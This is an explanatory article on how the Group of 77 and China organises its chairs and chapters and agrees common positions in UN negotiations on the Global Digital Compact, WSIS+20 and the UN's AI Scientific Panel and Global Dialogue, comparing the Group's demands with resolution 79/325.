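# How the Group of 77 and China forms common positions in UN digital and AI negotiations

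## What is the Group of 77 and China, and how are its chair and chapters organised?

The Group of 77 and China is a coalition of 134 developing countries that negotiate as a bloc at the United Nations, mainly on trade, finance and development. Its members make up more than two thirds of the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, so the Group generally wins when its members vote together. In recent years it has also negotiated on digital policy and artificial intelligence (AI), including the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN members adopted in September 2024. It then negotiated on the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance, which the Assembly created in August 2025, and on the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in December 2025. Each time, governments as different as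 those of Singapore and South Sudan had to agree on a position that one delegation could present for all of them.

The Group dates from 15 June 1964, when seventy-seven developing countries signed a joint declaration in Geneva at the close of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), now a permanent UN body. They wanted reforms to an international economy that had left them out of its growth, and they expected to get more by bargaining together. Their ministers first met in Algiers in October 1967 and adopted the Charter of Algiers, and the Group gradually set up permanent offices after that. Its website still describes its purpose as promoting its members' collective economic interests and strengthening their joint negotiating capacity. Julius Nyerere, then president of Tanzania, said more bluntly in 1979, "Ours is basically a unity of opposition." *The Group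 of 77 and Global Dialogue* (Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the Group makes decisions, opens with that quotation. The study, by researchers in Germany and Latin America, draws heavily on confidential interviews with delegates and UN staff, and much of what outsiders know about the Group's closed meetings comes from it.

China is named separately because it and the Group of 77 disagree about whether it is a member, a question they have not needed to settle. The Group's 2022 description of itself lists 133 member states "plus China", which makes 134, and adds that it has only one kind of member and no observers. According to Wikipedia's *Group of 77*, China does not consider itself a member. Official Chinese language fits that account. In June 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson called China the Group's "closest cooperation partner", rather than a member, as Xinhua's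 *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024) reported. Statements therefore go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". The distinction seems to matter little in negotiations, since one person whom Baumann and colleagues interviewed listed China among the most active participants in the Group's decisions.

### The chair and the secretariat

The Group's highest authority is formally the South Summit, a meeting of heads of state and government. It has met only three times, in Havana in 2000, Doha in 2005 and Kampala in January 2024. Foreign ministers meet each September in New York and adopt a declaration that sets the Group's direction for the new General Assembly session. The 2024 declaration has 407 paragraphs. Between these meetings, the chair handles the political work.

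The chair in New York is a country, and its diplomatic mission to the UN does the job. The chair rotates each year among three regions: Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments in the region whose turn it is agree on a candidate in informal consultations. The foreign ministers then designate that country by acclamation, meaning without a ballot, and it takes over in mid-January. Iraq was chosen this way for 2025. The Iraqi News Agency reported that Iraq was chosen after the Asia-Pacific Group discussed its candidacy at a meeting, and in the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024) the ministers welcomed Iraq's "election by acclamation". The election can also take place after the annual ministerial meeting. The Group of 77's calendar of meetings lists a separate election for the 2014 chair on 7 November 2013, six weeks after that year's ministerial meeting.

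Cuba held the chair in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025, and Uruguay holds it in 2026. Rwanda will take over in January 2027. Ministers elected it by acclamation at their fiftieth annual meeting, according to RNA News' *Rwanda elected Chairperson of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). Baumann and colleagues' list of New York chairs shows the position rotating from Latin America and the Caribbean to Africa to Asia-Pacific without a break from 1990 to 2024. Iraq, Uruguay and Rwanda continue that sequence. If it holds, an Asia-Pacific country will chair the group in 2028.

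A one-year term is short for these negotiations. The Group's chair passed from Cuba to Uganda halfway through the Global Digital Compact negotiations, while the AI talks and the twenty-year review both concluded during Iraq's year. The Non-Aligned Movement, an overlapping coalition that focuses more on security, gives its chair three years. A delegate from a country in both bodies told Baumann and colleagues that the Movement's chairs and coordinators know their subjects better in the second and third years. The Group's shorter term is meant to prevent any country from gaining a lasting hold on the office.

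Diplomats from the global North told the same researchers that the choice of chairs puzzled them. They saw many chairs as either small states with few diplomats, such as Antigua and Barbuda, or states caught up in geopolitical conflict, such as Cuba and Yemen. The list of chairs only partly supports this view. Since 1990, South Africa has chaired twice and Argentina, Indonesia and Thailand once each, but India and Brazil have not chaired. Baumann and colleagues suggest that mistrust and rivalry within regions may keep the larger members out. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a chair needs its region's agreement.

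Palestine's 2019 chairmanship was unusual because Palestine is a full member of the Group but only an observer at the UN. The General Assembly had to pass a resolution, with 146 votes in favour, before Palestine could submit proposals and raise points of order on the Group's behalf (Timossi, 2019, *Developing Country Coalitions in Multilateral Negotiations*).

The chair speaks for the Group and brings its members together, but it cannot decide for them. In most negotiations it leaves the bargaining to a coordinator, another member's delegation that has taken on the subject. The country that holds the chair also brings its own disputes to the post. In an opinion article published as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the communications specialist Laura Noella Rwiliriza points out that the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo remains unresolved and that the Congo will sit on the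 Security Council throughout 2027. As chair, Rwanda will have to keep its dispute with the Congo separate from its work for the Group's 134 members, which include the Congo.

A small permanent secretariat at UN headquarters supports the chair. The Group's 2022 description gives it a wide mandate, including following up decisions, coordinating cooperation among developing countries and keeping in touch with the Group's offices in other cities. People interviewed by Baumann and colleagues said it mostly provides administrative support, while the chair handles political coordination. The secretariat may lack the resources to carry out its full mandate, which would explain the difference. In their 2024 declaration, the Group's ministers recalled a request for a working group to study how to strengthen the secretariat and meet its needs for money and staff. They also pressed members who had fallen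 behind with contributions to pay.

### How a General Assembly text comes about

For most large UN agreements of the kind discussed here, the president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the talks and draft the text for all member states. Usually one is from a developing country and the other from a developed one. For high-level meetings in September 2019, Timossi lists Thailand with Hungary, the Bahamas with Sweden, Ghana with Canada and Fiji with Ireland. A co-facilitator may well come from one of the Group's members, but does not represent the Group. After hearing opening views, the co-facilitators circulate the first full text, called a zero draft. States and groups comment on it over several rounds, and the co-facilitators respond with numbered revisions (Rev 1, Rev 2). When they think agreement is near, they can put the text under a silence procedure,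 which means it counts as agreed unless a state or group objects ("breaks silence") before a deadline. The Assembly then adopts the text, usually by consensus, which requires only that nobody formally objects.

### The chapters outside New York

Several of the UN agencies that deal with digital questions have their headquarters outside New York. The Group has local organisations, called chapters, in five other UN cities: Geneva, Paris, Vienna, Nairobi and Rome. Each chapter has its own chair, who also serves for one year. In Washington, a related body called the Group of 24 does similar work at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

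Accounts differ on how closely the chapters work together. The Group's description gives the secretariat the task of "overall coordination" with them. Timossi reported in 2019 that the coordinators of all six chapters, including New York, met once a year under New York's leadership, and he thought the arrangement needed improvement. Five years later, Baumann and colleagues found that the chapters operated independently, with "minimal coordination" between them. The ministers' declaration of September 2024 supports this later account. In it, the ministers recalled requesting a working group whose tasks included identifying "common modalities to facilitate interchapter cooperation", but they set no date for its report beyond "an appropriate time".

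**Geneva** is the Group's oldest seat and its busiest on digital matters. UNCTAD works there on electronic commerce and the digital economy. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up the World Summit on the Information Society, also meets there, as does the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The Group speaks regularly at UNCTAD. In a statement to UNCTAD's governing board in February 2023, it recommended regional arrangements for fields that do not suit trade rules or in which developing countries cannot yet take on binding commitments, such as the digital economy and data governance. That June, Tanzania's ambassador, Maimuna Tarishi, spoke for all members on UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report*.

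In May 2024 the Group of 77 (2024) welcomed the agreed conclusions of UNCTAD's expert group on e-commerce and the digital economy, but noted that they did not include everything it had proposed. The Group of 77 (2025) raised AI a year later, at a meeting on investment in the digital economy, where it asked UNCTAD to help developing countries gain "meaningful representation in global digital and AI governance". It also cited an estimated gap of at least 1.6 trillion dollars in digital infrastructure, most of it in developing countries. In October 2025 the group's ministers came to Geneva and issued a declaration for UNCTAD's sixteenth conference (Group of 77, 2025).

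All of these were UNCTAD occasions. The Group's website links the Geneva office only to UNCTAD, and Contexto's *Perú culmina presidencia del G77 y China* (2026), a Peruvian notice of the handover from Peru to Kenya in January 2026, also describes the office as the Group's presidency at UNCTAD. Members may also coordinate at the ITU or in the science and technology commission, but a joint statement at UNCTAD is not evidence of that. Even at UNCTAD, the Geneva chapter does not have full control. In January 2023 it complained that the discussion of UNCTAD's yearly programme left out several issues of interest to members because the process and its strict document format were driven from New York.

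**Vienna** hosts the UN bodies for industrial development and for drugs and crime, as well as the commission that drafts model laws on international trade, including electronic commerce. Baumann and colleagues count the Vienna and Geneva chapters as political forces in their own right. Timossi reports that the Vienna chapter held 126 meetings in 2018 alone, and credits an unusually active secretariat. The chapter is still functioning, and Kenya passed its chair to India on 20 January 2026, according to *Myanmar Permanent Representative Attends Handover Ceremony of the Chairmanship of the G77* (Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The main digital negotiation in the city in these years was over the UN convention against cybercrime, which governments negotiated partly in Vienna and partly in New York and which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The chapter's meetings in 2018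 covered the crime office, so some coordination on the convention would be unsurprising, but it remains unclear whether the Group as such took part in the talks or had a common position in them.

**Paris** matters because it is home to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. **Nairobi** is home to the UN's programmes for the environment and for human settlements, where the energy use of data centres and the use of digital technology in cities can come up. Baumann and colleagues remark that both chapters "appear inactive", but they do so in a parenthesis and cite no interview, so the remark deserves some caution. The Group's website still lists both chapters. In 2019 both had chairs, Iraq in Paris and Palestine in Nairobi, but that is weak evidence about the years since 2023, when most of the UN's AI business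 began. It is therefore uncertain whether either chapter is active today or has spoken on AI.

The Nairobi chapter's difficulties in 2019 show how a chapter can become inactive. The chair was due to come from Latin America and the Caribbean, but countries there could not agree on a candidate. The turn eventually passed to Asia, and Palestine became chair only after the UN Environment Assembly in March, the chapter's main meeting of the year. Timossi proposed that each chapter elect a vice-chair who would automatically become chair the following year.

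In Rome, where the UN's food and agriculture agencies are based, the Group meets regularly but produces little. About 20 members attend, and one delegate there could remember only two Group statements in four years.

### The Geneva consultation of February 2024

A chapter can be involved in a negotiation that takes place in another city. On 22 February 2024, Indonesia's mission in Geneva convened the Group's members there for informal consultations on the Global Digital Compact, which was being negotiated in New York. The co-facilitators did not issue their zero draft until April, so there was still time for views from Geneva to inform the Group's position.

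Staff from the South Centre, the Group's main source of outside expertise, gave a presentation at the meeting. The Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, established in 1995 and based in Geneva. It writes studies and position papers and works regularly with the Group, which has no comparable research staff of its own. Timossi describes technical support beyond digital matters, in climate negotiations and to the Vienna chapter on investment disputes. He is a former official of the Centre, which also published his paper, so his high opinion of its influence should be discounted somewhat, but the support itself is well documented.

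One public record of the discussion is the speech by Iran's delegate, which Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Iran's Statement Before G77 and China Informal Consultations* (2024). The delegate thanked the Indonesian mission and the South Centre, then listed the subjects on which members should work together: the digital divide, technology transfer, data governance and privacy, training and financial support. Nearly every sentence is an appeal for coordination. The delegate proposed no wording for the compact and did not mention an agreed Geneva position or a message to colleagues in New York.

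It would therefore be wrong to credit the consultation with shaping what the Group later said in New York. If it had any effect, this was most likely through capitals, since each government instructs its missions in both Geneva and New York. But Baumann and colleagues found that some missions in New York receive instructions on all relevant matters, while in others much depends on the individual diplomat. The Geneva discussion could have guided one New York delegation closely and never reached another.

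## How do more than 130 states agree on one position?

The Group usually has written positions before a negotiation opens in New York. Its leaders and ministers adopt long declarations, which work as standing mandates. Every member has already accepted the wording, so a negotiator can reuse it with little risk that another member will object.

The Group of 77's main mandate on digital matters is its *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023), which heads of state and government adopted in Cuba in September 2023. They agreed to work towards a "strong and concerted position" on the Global Digital Compact, on the Summit of the Future at which governments would adopt it, and on the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). They also agreed that the original World Summit's texts, from Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, should supply the guiding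 principles for digital cooperation, and that the Compact should be part of an international technology framework that gave developing countries preferential access to advanced technology. The declaration mentions AI once, at the end of a paragraph on connectivity. Ten days after its adoption, Cuba sent the declaration to the Secretary-General with the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 September 2023 from the Representative of Cuba* (2023), which made it an official UN document.

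The leaders met again in Kampala in January 2024. Their *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (Group of 77, 2024) rejected "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that states impose without a Security Council mandate, and called on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba. According to Baumann and colleagues, it also asked for an international technology framework. The foreign ministers' yearly declarations are also mandates, and by Baumann and colleagues' count they grew from 10 paragraphs in 1964 to 73 in 1997 and 343 in 2023. They attribute part of this growth to members accepting each other's national concerns to win support for their own. Both summit texts use the phrase "community of shared future for humankind", which Baumann and colleagues treat as Chinese diplomatic language. A mandate this long supports almost any demand a member might make, but it gives negotiators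 little help in deciding which demands to drop.

### The coordinator

The chair leaves most of the bargaining to coordinators because the Assembly negotiates dozens of resolutions a year, too many for one mission. The Group has no procedure for appointing coordinators, and a Group source told Baumann and colleagues that "whoever volunteers" gets the job. The coordinator gathers members' views and then bargains with the negotiators for the European Union, the United States, Britain and a joint team from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Someone from the chair's mission may sit in, but usually says nothing.

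The talks in early 2025 on the Assembly's modalities resolution, which sets the procedure for the WSIS+20 review, show this split. Iraq chaired the Group and spoke for it at the start and end of the talks. On 14 February the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Lithuania and Kenya, presented their zero draft, and Iraq responded with a *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) that asked for "an appropriate preparatory process". At the adoption in late March, in another *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), Iraq welcomed the agreement on a "technical rollover", which presumably means that the procedure of the previous review carried over with few changes. It also thanked Uganda for its work as coordinator, a job Uganda may have taken because it had chaired the Group until January. The February statement does not mention Uganda, so someone relying on these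 statements would not have known who was negotiating until the talks had ended.

Countries that volunteer to coordinate tend to have strong views on the subject. Northern delegates complained to the researchers that coordinators slip their own countries' positions into the Group's, and the example they gave most often was Cuba on sanctions. One delegate thought a coordinator's position was so far from the Group's that she called other members into the room.

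### Inside the meetings

Most of what follows about the Group's internal meetings is based on interviews by Baumann and colleagues. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they spoke with 42 people in 36 interviews, mainly in New York and partly in Rome. Sixteen interviews were with delegates from developed countries, ten with delegates from the Group's members, nine with independent experts and one with UN staff. People who negotiate against the Group therefore outnumber people who sit in its meetings. To keep the interviews confidential, the researchers took notes instead of recording, so nobody outside the team can check what was said. But the study numbers its interviews, so readers can often work out what kind of person made a claim.

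A delegate from a member state said that the Group has "no defined procedure". The one firm rule seems to be that a delegation must be in the room to influence the outcome. The Group generally holds no virtual meetings, has no system for sending in comments and shares no minutes. Members can spend hours on a single paragraph. If the experts who normally attend cannot settle an objection, ambassadors take it up. Members can also ask the chair for a ruling but rarely do, because they expect the chair to help them agree and leave the decision to them. The Group decides everything by consensus, a principle that its ministers made official in 1979. In practice, a text is agreed once nobody present objects, so a country that could not send anyone is counted as consenting.

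Estimates of how many members take an active part are 10, 15 and "less than 30". Judging by how the study uses the same interviews elsewhere, two of these figures appear to come from Northern delegates and the other from an outside observer. They are impressions from people who do not normally attend the group's meetings, but staffing levels make them plausible. In September 2024 Cuba had 45 staff at its mission, Egypt 22 and Pakistan 17, while many other members had between five and ten. A delegate from a small developing country said that the regular coordination meetings alone would take up half her working week.

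On technical subjects, attending meetings may not be enough to influence the group's position. One member's delegate reportedly complained, "I can't argue with G77 colleagues on artificial intelligence," because his capital had sent him no position and he had no sound analysis to rely on. The researchers seem to have heard this second-hand, and it is a single case. But it points to a weakness in deciding by consensus, because members change the text by objecting, and a delegate without instructions has little basis for an objection.

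The system still helps small missions because a coordinator negotiates for all 134 members. A mission of five people doesn't have to follow and negotiate every text alone, and a small state with one strong concern can attend just for the discussion of the paragraph that matters to it. The absence of minutes may also help people speak more frankly. Baumann and colleagues see a big advantage in members not having to engage fully on every topic, but add that many stay away because they lack staff, not because they trust the others.

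Once members agree, the coordinator takes their position into the wider negotiation, sometimes with written proposals. In the talks on the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of the Summit of the Future, the Group of 77 referred to a letter in which it had rejected caveats on technology transfer, and promised further written inputs. The members must then approve any compromise. A Northern delegate told Baumann and colleagues that the Group's negotiators have no authorised fall-back positions, whereas the European Union gives its negotiators some room to compromise. That claim rests on one interview, but delegates on both sides described coordinators struggling to get changes approved. During the talks on the declaration for the 2023 summit on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the Group apparently met until four in the morning.

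This rigidity can strengthen the Group's bargaining position. A coordinator who cannot concede anything without asking 134 governments has a credible reason to refuse, and counterparts facing a deadline may find it easier to give way. The Group can also lose a good offer that arrives too late to take back to members. The Group is not solely to blame for slow talks. *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?*, a Global Observatory article by two of the study's authors, notes that Northern states sometimes send junior delegates who lack the influence to win support for a deal at home, and occasionally propose language that divides the Group.

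### Four routes

Baumann and colleagues describe four ways in which this process can end. They do not say how often each occurs.

When the Group cannot agree, its members are free to speak for themselves. Such failures may be more common than the Group's reputation suggests, and members sometimes do not seek a common position on a subject they know will divide them. In the Summit of the Future talks, the Group had no common position on peace and security or on youth, but it did negotiate as one on science, technology and digital cooperation.

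**Overriding opposition** means a powerful member or faction pushes a position through. This can fail publicly, as it did when the Group's draft of a resolution on women in development dropped a passage on "multiple and intersecting forms of discrimination". Thirty-seven members, mostly Latin American, joined Northern states in voting to restore the passage, and together they outvoted the 60 members who opposed it.

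A **veto** occurs when one member's objection removes the substance of a proposal. A delegate from a small state said other members had "killed" its ideas on debt. Elsewhere, the study attributes such blocking to China, a major creditor.

**Bypassing the Group** means tabling a resolution without first seeking a common position, then relying on members to vote for it. African states did this in 2023 with a resolution to start work on a binding tax convention, although the Group's ministers had asked only for a stronger UN tax committee. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 125 votes to 48, with no Group member voting against it and four abstaining. Singapore voted in favour but raised concerns similar to those of Northern states. Two months later, the Kampala summit endorsed the process, making it a Group position.

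### Why members stay together

The study offers three explanations for the Group's unity, two of them adapted from work by the political scientist Keisuke Iida in 1988. The first is shared interest, since many members are vulnerable to an international economy that they do little to shape. This explanation has weakened as some members have grown rich. The second is reciprocity. Members support causes that matter little to them and expect the same in return, without keeping an exact tally. A delegate who was asked about her country's support for resolutions remote from its interests answered, "we do it to show solidarity to other countries". The third is a common opponent. Because the Group confronts the North, members risk repercussions if they break ranks on any subject, and interviewees described pressure on delegates who did so.

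Reciprocity and a common opponent probably explain the prominence of sanctions better than shared interest does. Some interviewees said that sanctions harm development well beyond the countries they target. Others, including some critical of the members most affected, saw sanctions as a national grievance that distracts the Group. Members who are indifferent to the subject have little reason to contest it.

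Votes give a more objective measure of unity. Following Iida, Baumann and colleagues calculated a defection ratio for each Assembly session since 2015:

defection ratio = 100 × (members' votes against + abstentions) ÷ (resolutions voted on × members present)

The average defection rate was about 10 per cent across all adopted resolutions that went to a vote, and about 3 per cent across those the Group sponsored. If all 134 members were present, that would be roughly 13 defections per vote in the first case and four in the second.

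These figures are weaker evidence of common positions than they seem. The Assembly adopts about 320 resolutions a year, and in this period at most 110 of them went to a vote. The ratio leaves out absences and compares members' votes with the resolution, which need not match any agreed Group position. The lower figure also reflects selection, because the Group is unlikely to sponsor a text on which it is badly split. Votes also come at the end of the process, so they do not show how members reached their positions. The tax resolution, for example, counts as a case of high unity, although the Group had not negotiated it at all.

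### The chair's letter of 2023

Formally, the chair cannot decide for the members, but a letter sent in the Group's name can take effect before anyone has checked it. In the first half of 2023 Cuba, then the chair, wrote to Germany and Namibia, the co-facilitators of the Summit of the Future, and asked them to stop the preparations, which then stopped. Cuba argued that too many processes were running at once and that the UN should concentrate on that year's SDG summit.

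Baumann and colleagues' interviewees said that Cuba had not properly consulted the members, and that even Namibia, itself a member, had not known. Some of this is hearsay from UN staff and Northern diplomats, to whom unhappy members had complained. The study also reports that members generally agreed the SDG summit deserved attention, so Cuba may have said roughly what many of them thought, even if it did not consult them properly.

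The episode suggests that much of the chair's practical power comes from signing for the Group. Because there were no shared minutes, outsiders had no record to check the letter against, and a member that wanted to disown it would have had to contradict its own chair.

### A draft with the Group's changes in it

The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs has posted one of the Group's working texts, titled *Zero Draft* (UN DESA, 2025). It is a copy of the WSIS+20 zero draft with the Group's changes typed in. The text is plainly unfinished, and two of its notes still call the Group's position paper on the Compact a "passion paper".

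Square brackets enclose words that the Group wanted removed or had not accepted, and a slash often introduces a replacement. For example, the Group changed "welcome" to "[welcome]/note" in the co-facilitators' text on the growth of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. New paragraphs take Latin suffixes (7 bis, 7 ter) to keep the original numbering, and "alt" marks an alternative version, such as "10 alt", which merges paragraphs 10 and 11. The Group also asked the co-facilitators why an "enabling environment" needed the qualifiers "predictable and transparent", and where they had found the figure that e-commerce makes up about 20 per cent of retail trade.

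Many additions are tagged with their source, such as the Tunis Agenda, the Assembly's December 2024 resolution on information technology for development, or the Group's position paper on the Compact. These tags mark agreed language. Citing a UN text reminds Northern negotiators that their governments have accepted the wording before. Only the Group's members agreed to the position paper, so citing it can persuade only them. Passages without a precedent are labeled "new language".

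The sanctions paragraph, 7 ter, is tagged to the position paper and marked "keep". Its wording goes back to the Havana Declaration, which said that states with a "monopoly and dominance" in information technology "should not" use it for "containment and suppression" of other states' development. The WSIS+20 text says they "must refrain" from doing so. The next sentence is garbled, as if someone had joined two versions without finishing the edit. Six more inserted paragraphs object to coercive or unilateral measures, in places as far apart as the introduction and the chapter on developing the WSIS framework. Perhaps several members sent in the same demand and the coordinator kept every version, or the Group may have wanted spare paragraphs to trade away. In either case, the compiled text gives more space to sanctions than most members' own interests would explain.

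The human rights chapter has almost no edits. Instead, it has a short list headed "The group's position", in which the Group asks for balance, emphasis on the right to development and a mention of sanctions. The Group also notes that it "is still discussing" how to address newer issues. This is rare written evidence that the Group agreed on principles before it agreed on wording.

On AI the additions are long and mostly concern resources. They repeat commitments from the Compact, welcome a report by the Secretary-General as a step towards a global fund for AI, and ask for training, joint research and technology transfer. They also ask for more help, in particular from "developed countries and those developing countries in a position to do so", which lets China and other better-off members appear as donors without obliging the rest. Another paragraph calls for "open application scenarios for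 'AI Plus'". China probably proposed it, since AI Plus is the name of a Chinese government programme, although the draft does not name any contributor. Elsewhere the Group used the note "G77 reserve" to withhold its agreement, but no passage in the AI chapter carries that note. Members may have found it easy to agree on asking for resources. The Assembly had also created the AI Panel and AI Dialogue that August, which left less to argue about.

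Agreement on internet governance looks harder to reach. The additions affirm each state's sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use, and they refer at least four times to paragraph 68 of the Tunis Agenda, which gives all governments an equal role in international internet governance. According to one addition, progress on "enhanced cooperation", the Agenda's term for putting that equal role into practice, "has been blocked" for twenty years. The co-facilitators' sentence defending an open and free internet is in brackets. Within it, a second pair of brackets encloses the clause rejecting "state-controlled" or fragmented networks, and a third encloses only the word "state-controlled". The nested brackets suggest that members disagreed about how much of the sentence to delete, but the draft does not record who objected to what.

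The Group also reserved its position on three paragraphs that would have made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, had it report its results to other UN bodies, and strengthened its secretariat. Yet the Group's earlier submission to the review had supported a permanent mandate, according to *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Some members may have had second thoughts once they saw the full text, but it is at least as likely that the Group still favoured permanence and was withholding its consent until it knew what it would get on enhanced cooperation.

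## What did the common position achieve in the AI and WSIS+20 negotiations?

When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left open who would sit on the Panel, who would choose its members and what the Dialogue would produce. The General Assembly negotiated these questions in New York from January to August 2025, with the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. Kenya negotiated for the Group as its coordinator, and Iraq delivered the Group's statements as chair.

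### From principles to red lines

At the first meeting, on 17 January, the Group offered only general principles. Speaking for the G77, Iraq talked mostly about the digital divide and the shortage of infrastructure and skills in developing countries. It wanted the Dialogue to have "a strong intergovernmental foundation" that would guide its format, location and participation. Few members could object to these principles, but they gave Kenya little to negotiate with.

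A month later the Group had a detailed design for the AI Panel and the Dialogue. In the G77 statement of 19 February, Iraq proposed modelling the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, whose members are governments. Government representatives would form a plenary, and states would elect a bureau with a fair share of seats for each region. Independent scientists would do the research in working groups. The Panel would publish annual reports and quarterly digests, and could commission new studies where too little was known, particularly about developing countries. The Dialogue would have one track for governments and another for academics, companies and civil society, and would lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks.

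Iraq later defended this design as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It would also have helped the Group, whose members could expect a majority in any plenary of governments and strong influence over the bureau's election, advantages they would not have with a panel of independent experts.

On 28 February the co-facilitators circulated an elements paper outlining possible terms. The Group's reply, a statement on 14 March, was much sharper than its earlier statements. Iraq said the Group "strongly rejects" a selection committee for the Panel, because states would nominate and elect the bureau themselves. The Group saw no need for high-level reviews of the Panel or the Dialogue. It opposed "connected" tracks in the Dialogue and did not want it to be a combination of existing meetings. It also argued that if the Dialogue met only once a year, it should not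 change location each time, because that could make it harder for developing countries to take part. The Group wanted the Panel to offer fellowships or training, like the IPCC's scholarships.

The Group was firm on other points, but its members were "still having internal discussions" about the secretariat. In February Iraq had suggested a dedicated office to coordinate the work. In March it would commit only to support from the UN Secretariat and the relevant agencies. This was late to be undecided, because Iraq described the meeting as the last opportunity to comment before the zero draft, which the co-facilitators issued five days later.

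### The demands and resolution 79/325

States went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and through the first revision three times later in May, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. There were three more revisions by 17 July. The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August, as resolution 79/325. The table compares the Group's February and March demands with that text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

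| Subject | The Group's demand | The Assembly's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition of the Panel | A plenary of governments, an elected bureau, and independent scientists in working groups | 40 experts in their personal capacity, who elect their own co-chairs and vice-chairs | Dropped |
| Nomination and appointment | States nominate and elect the bureau, with no selection committee | The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, with "due consideration" for states' nominations; the Assembly appoints them | Partly met |
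| Capacity building | Fellowships or training through the Panel | UN agencies should draw on the work of both bodies in their own programmes, within existing resources | Partly met |
| Tracks of the Dialogue | Separate tracks for governments and for everyone else | One multi-stakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments | Dropped |
| Location | No change of location each year | Alternation between Geneva and New York | Dropped |
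| Outcome of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks | A co-chairs' summary each year, then consultations among governments on "common understandings" | Partly met |

The Group lost on the basic structure of both the Panel and the Dialogue, while the European Union did better. At the adoption, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the multi-stakeholder nature of the Dialogue (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, 2025). The resolution provides for both. The governmental segment is part of a multi-stakeholder plenary, so it at most partly met the Group's demand for separate tracks, as the Group had rejected even a connection between the two.

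The Group regained part of its position on nominations late in the talks. The UN General Assembly's third revision (2025), dated 24 June, required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states and others. The co-facilitators dropped this requirement from the UN General Assembly's fourth revision (2025) on 17 July, but the final text restored it for nominations from member states. Kenya probably pressed for the change, since Iraq later named "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the Group's priorities. The drafts do not show who did, however, and other governments may also have wanted a say. The resolution also has no selection committee, but the Group had wanted elections instead, and the Secretary-General now draws up the list.

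By contrast, the planned outcome of the Dialogue became weaker after the third revision. In that revision, the co-facilitators added a negotiated text on AI governance, to take the form of an Assembly resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The July draft changed this to a declaration, and the August draft to consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. CADE reported that the idea of a resolution had been contentious and called the August wording the most significant change from the July draft. The Group still got more than a summary, since governments will have to consult each other, but nobody has to produce recommendations.

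Capacity building was the Group's first priority, but it is hard to say how much credit the Group deserves, because the EU also told the Assembly that the Panel and Dialogue would build capacity, particularly in developing countries. The Group's more specific request was for fellowships, and the Assembly created none. The general wording also became weaker. In the June draft, the Assembly decided that the Panel and Dialogue "shall contribute" to the agencies' capacity-building work. In the final version, it "encourages" the agencies to consider their contributions.

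The remaining demands had mixed results. The Assembly did not schedule separate high-level reviews of the Panel and Dialogue, but it may decide whether to continue their terms during the compact's review, which partly met the Group's demand. Alternating between two cities is a smaller change than moving to a new country every year, and many developing countries already have diplomats in both cities. The quarterly digests and commissioned studies were dropped, leaving one annual summary of existing research and thematic briefs when the Panel thinks they are necessary.

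In the G77 statement at the adoption, Iraq thanked Kenya for representing the Group throughout an "eight-month negotiation process". It said that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" and offered bridging proposals, but that this did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities, which were capacity building, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The list did not include the plenary of governments, the elected bureau or the fixed location. Kenya may always have expected to trade these away, or the Group may have chosen its priorities in August, when it already had the final text. The Group had given up most of its original design within five months, even though its coordinators often struggle to get changes approved.

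### The Panel and Dialogue in 2026

The Secretary-General chose his 40 candidates from more than 2,600, after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, the Inquirer reported. The 40 included people from Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, and two each from Germany and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, by then the Group's chair, regretted that there had to be a vote.

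The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Among the Group's members, Paraguay voted against and Tunisia abstained. Their reasons are unclear because neither is among the speakers in the UN's summary of the meeting. Ukraine, which also abstained, objected to the expert Russia had nominated.

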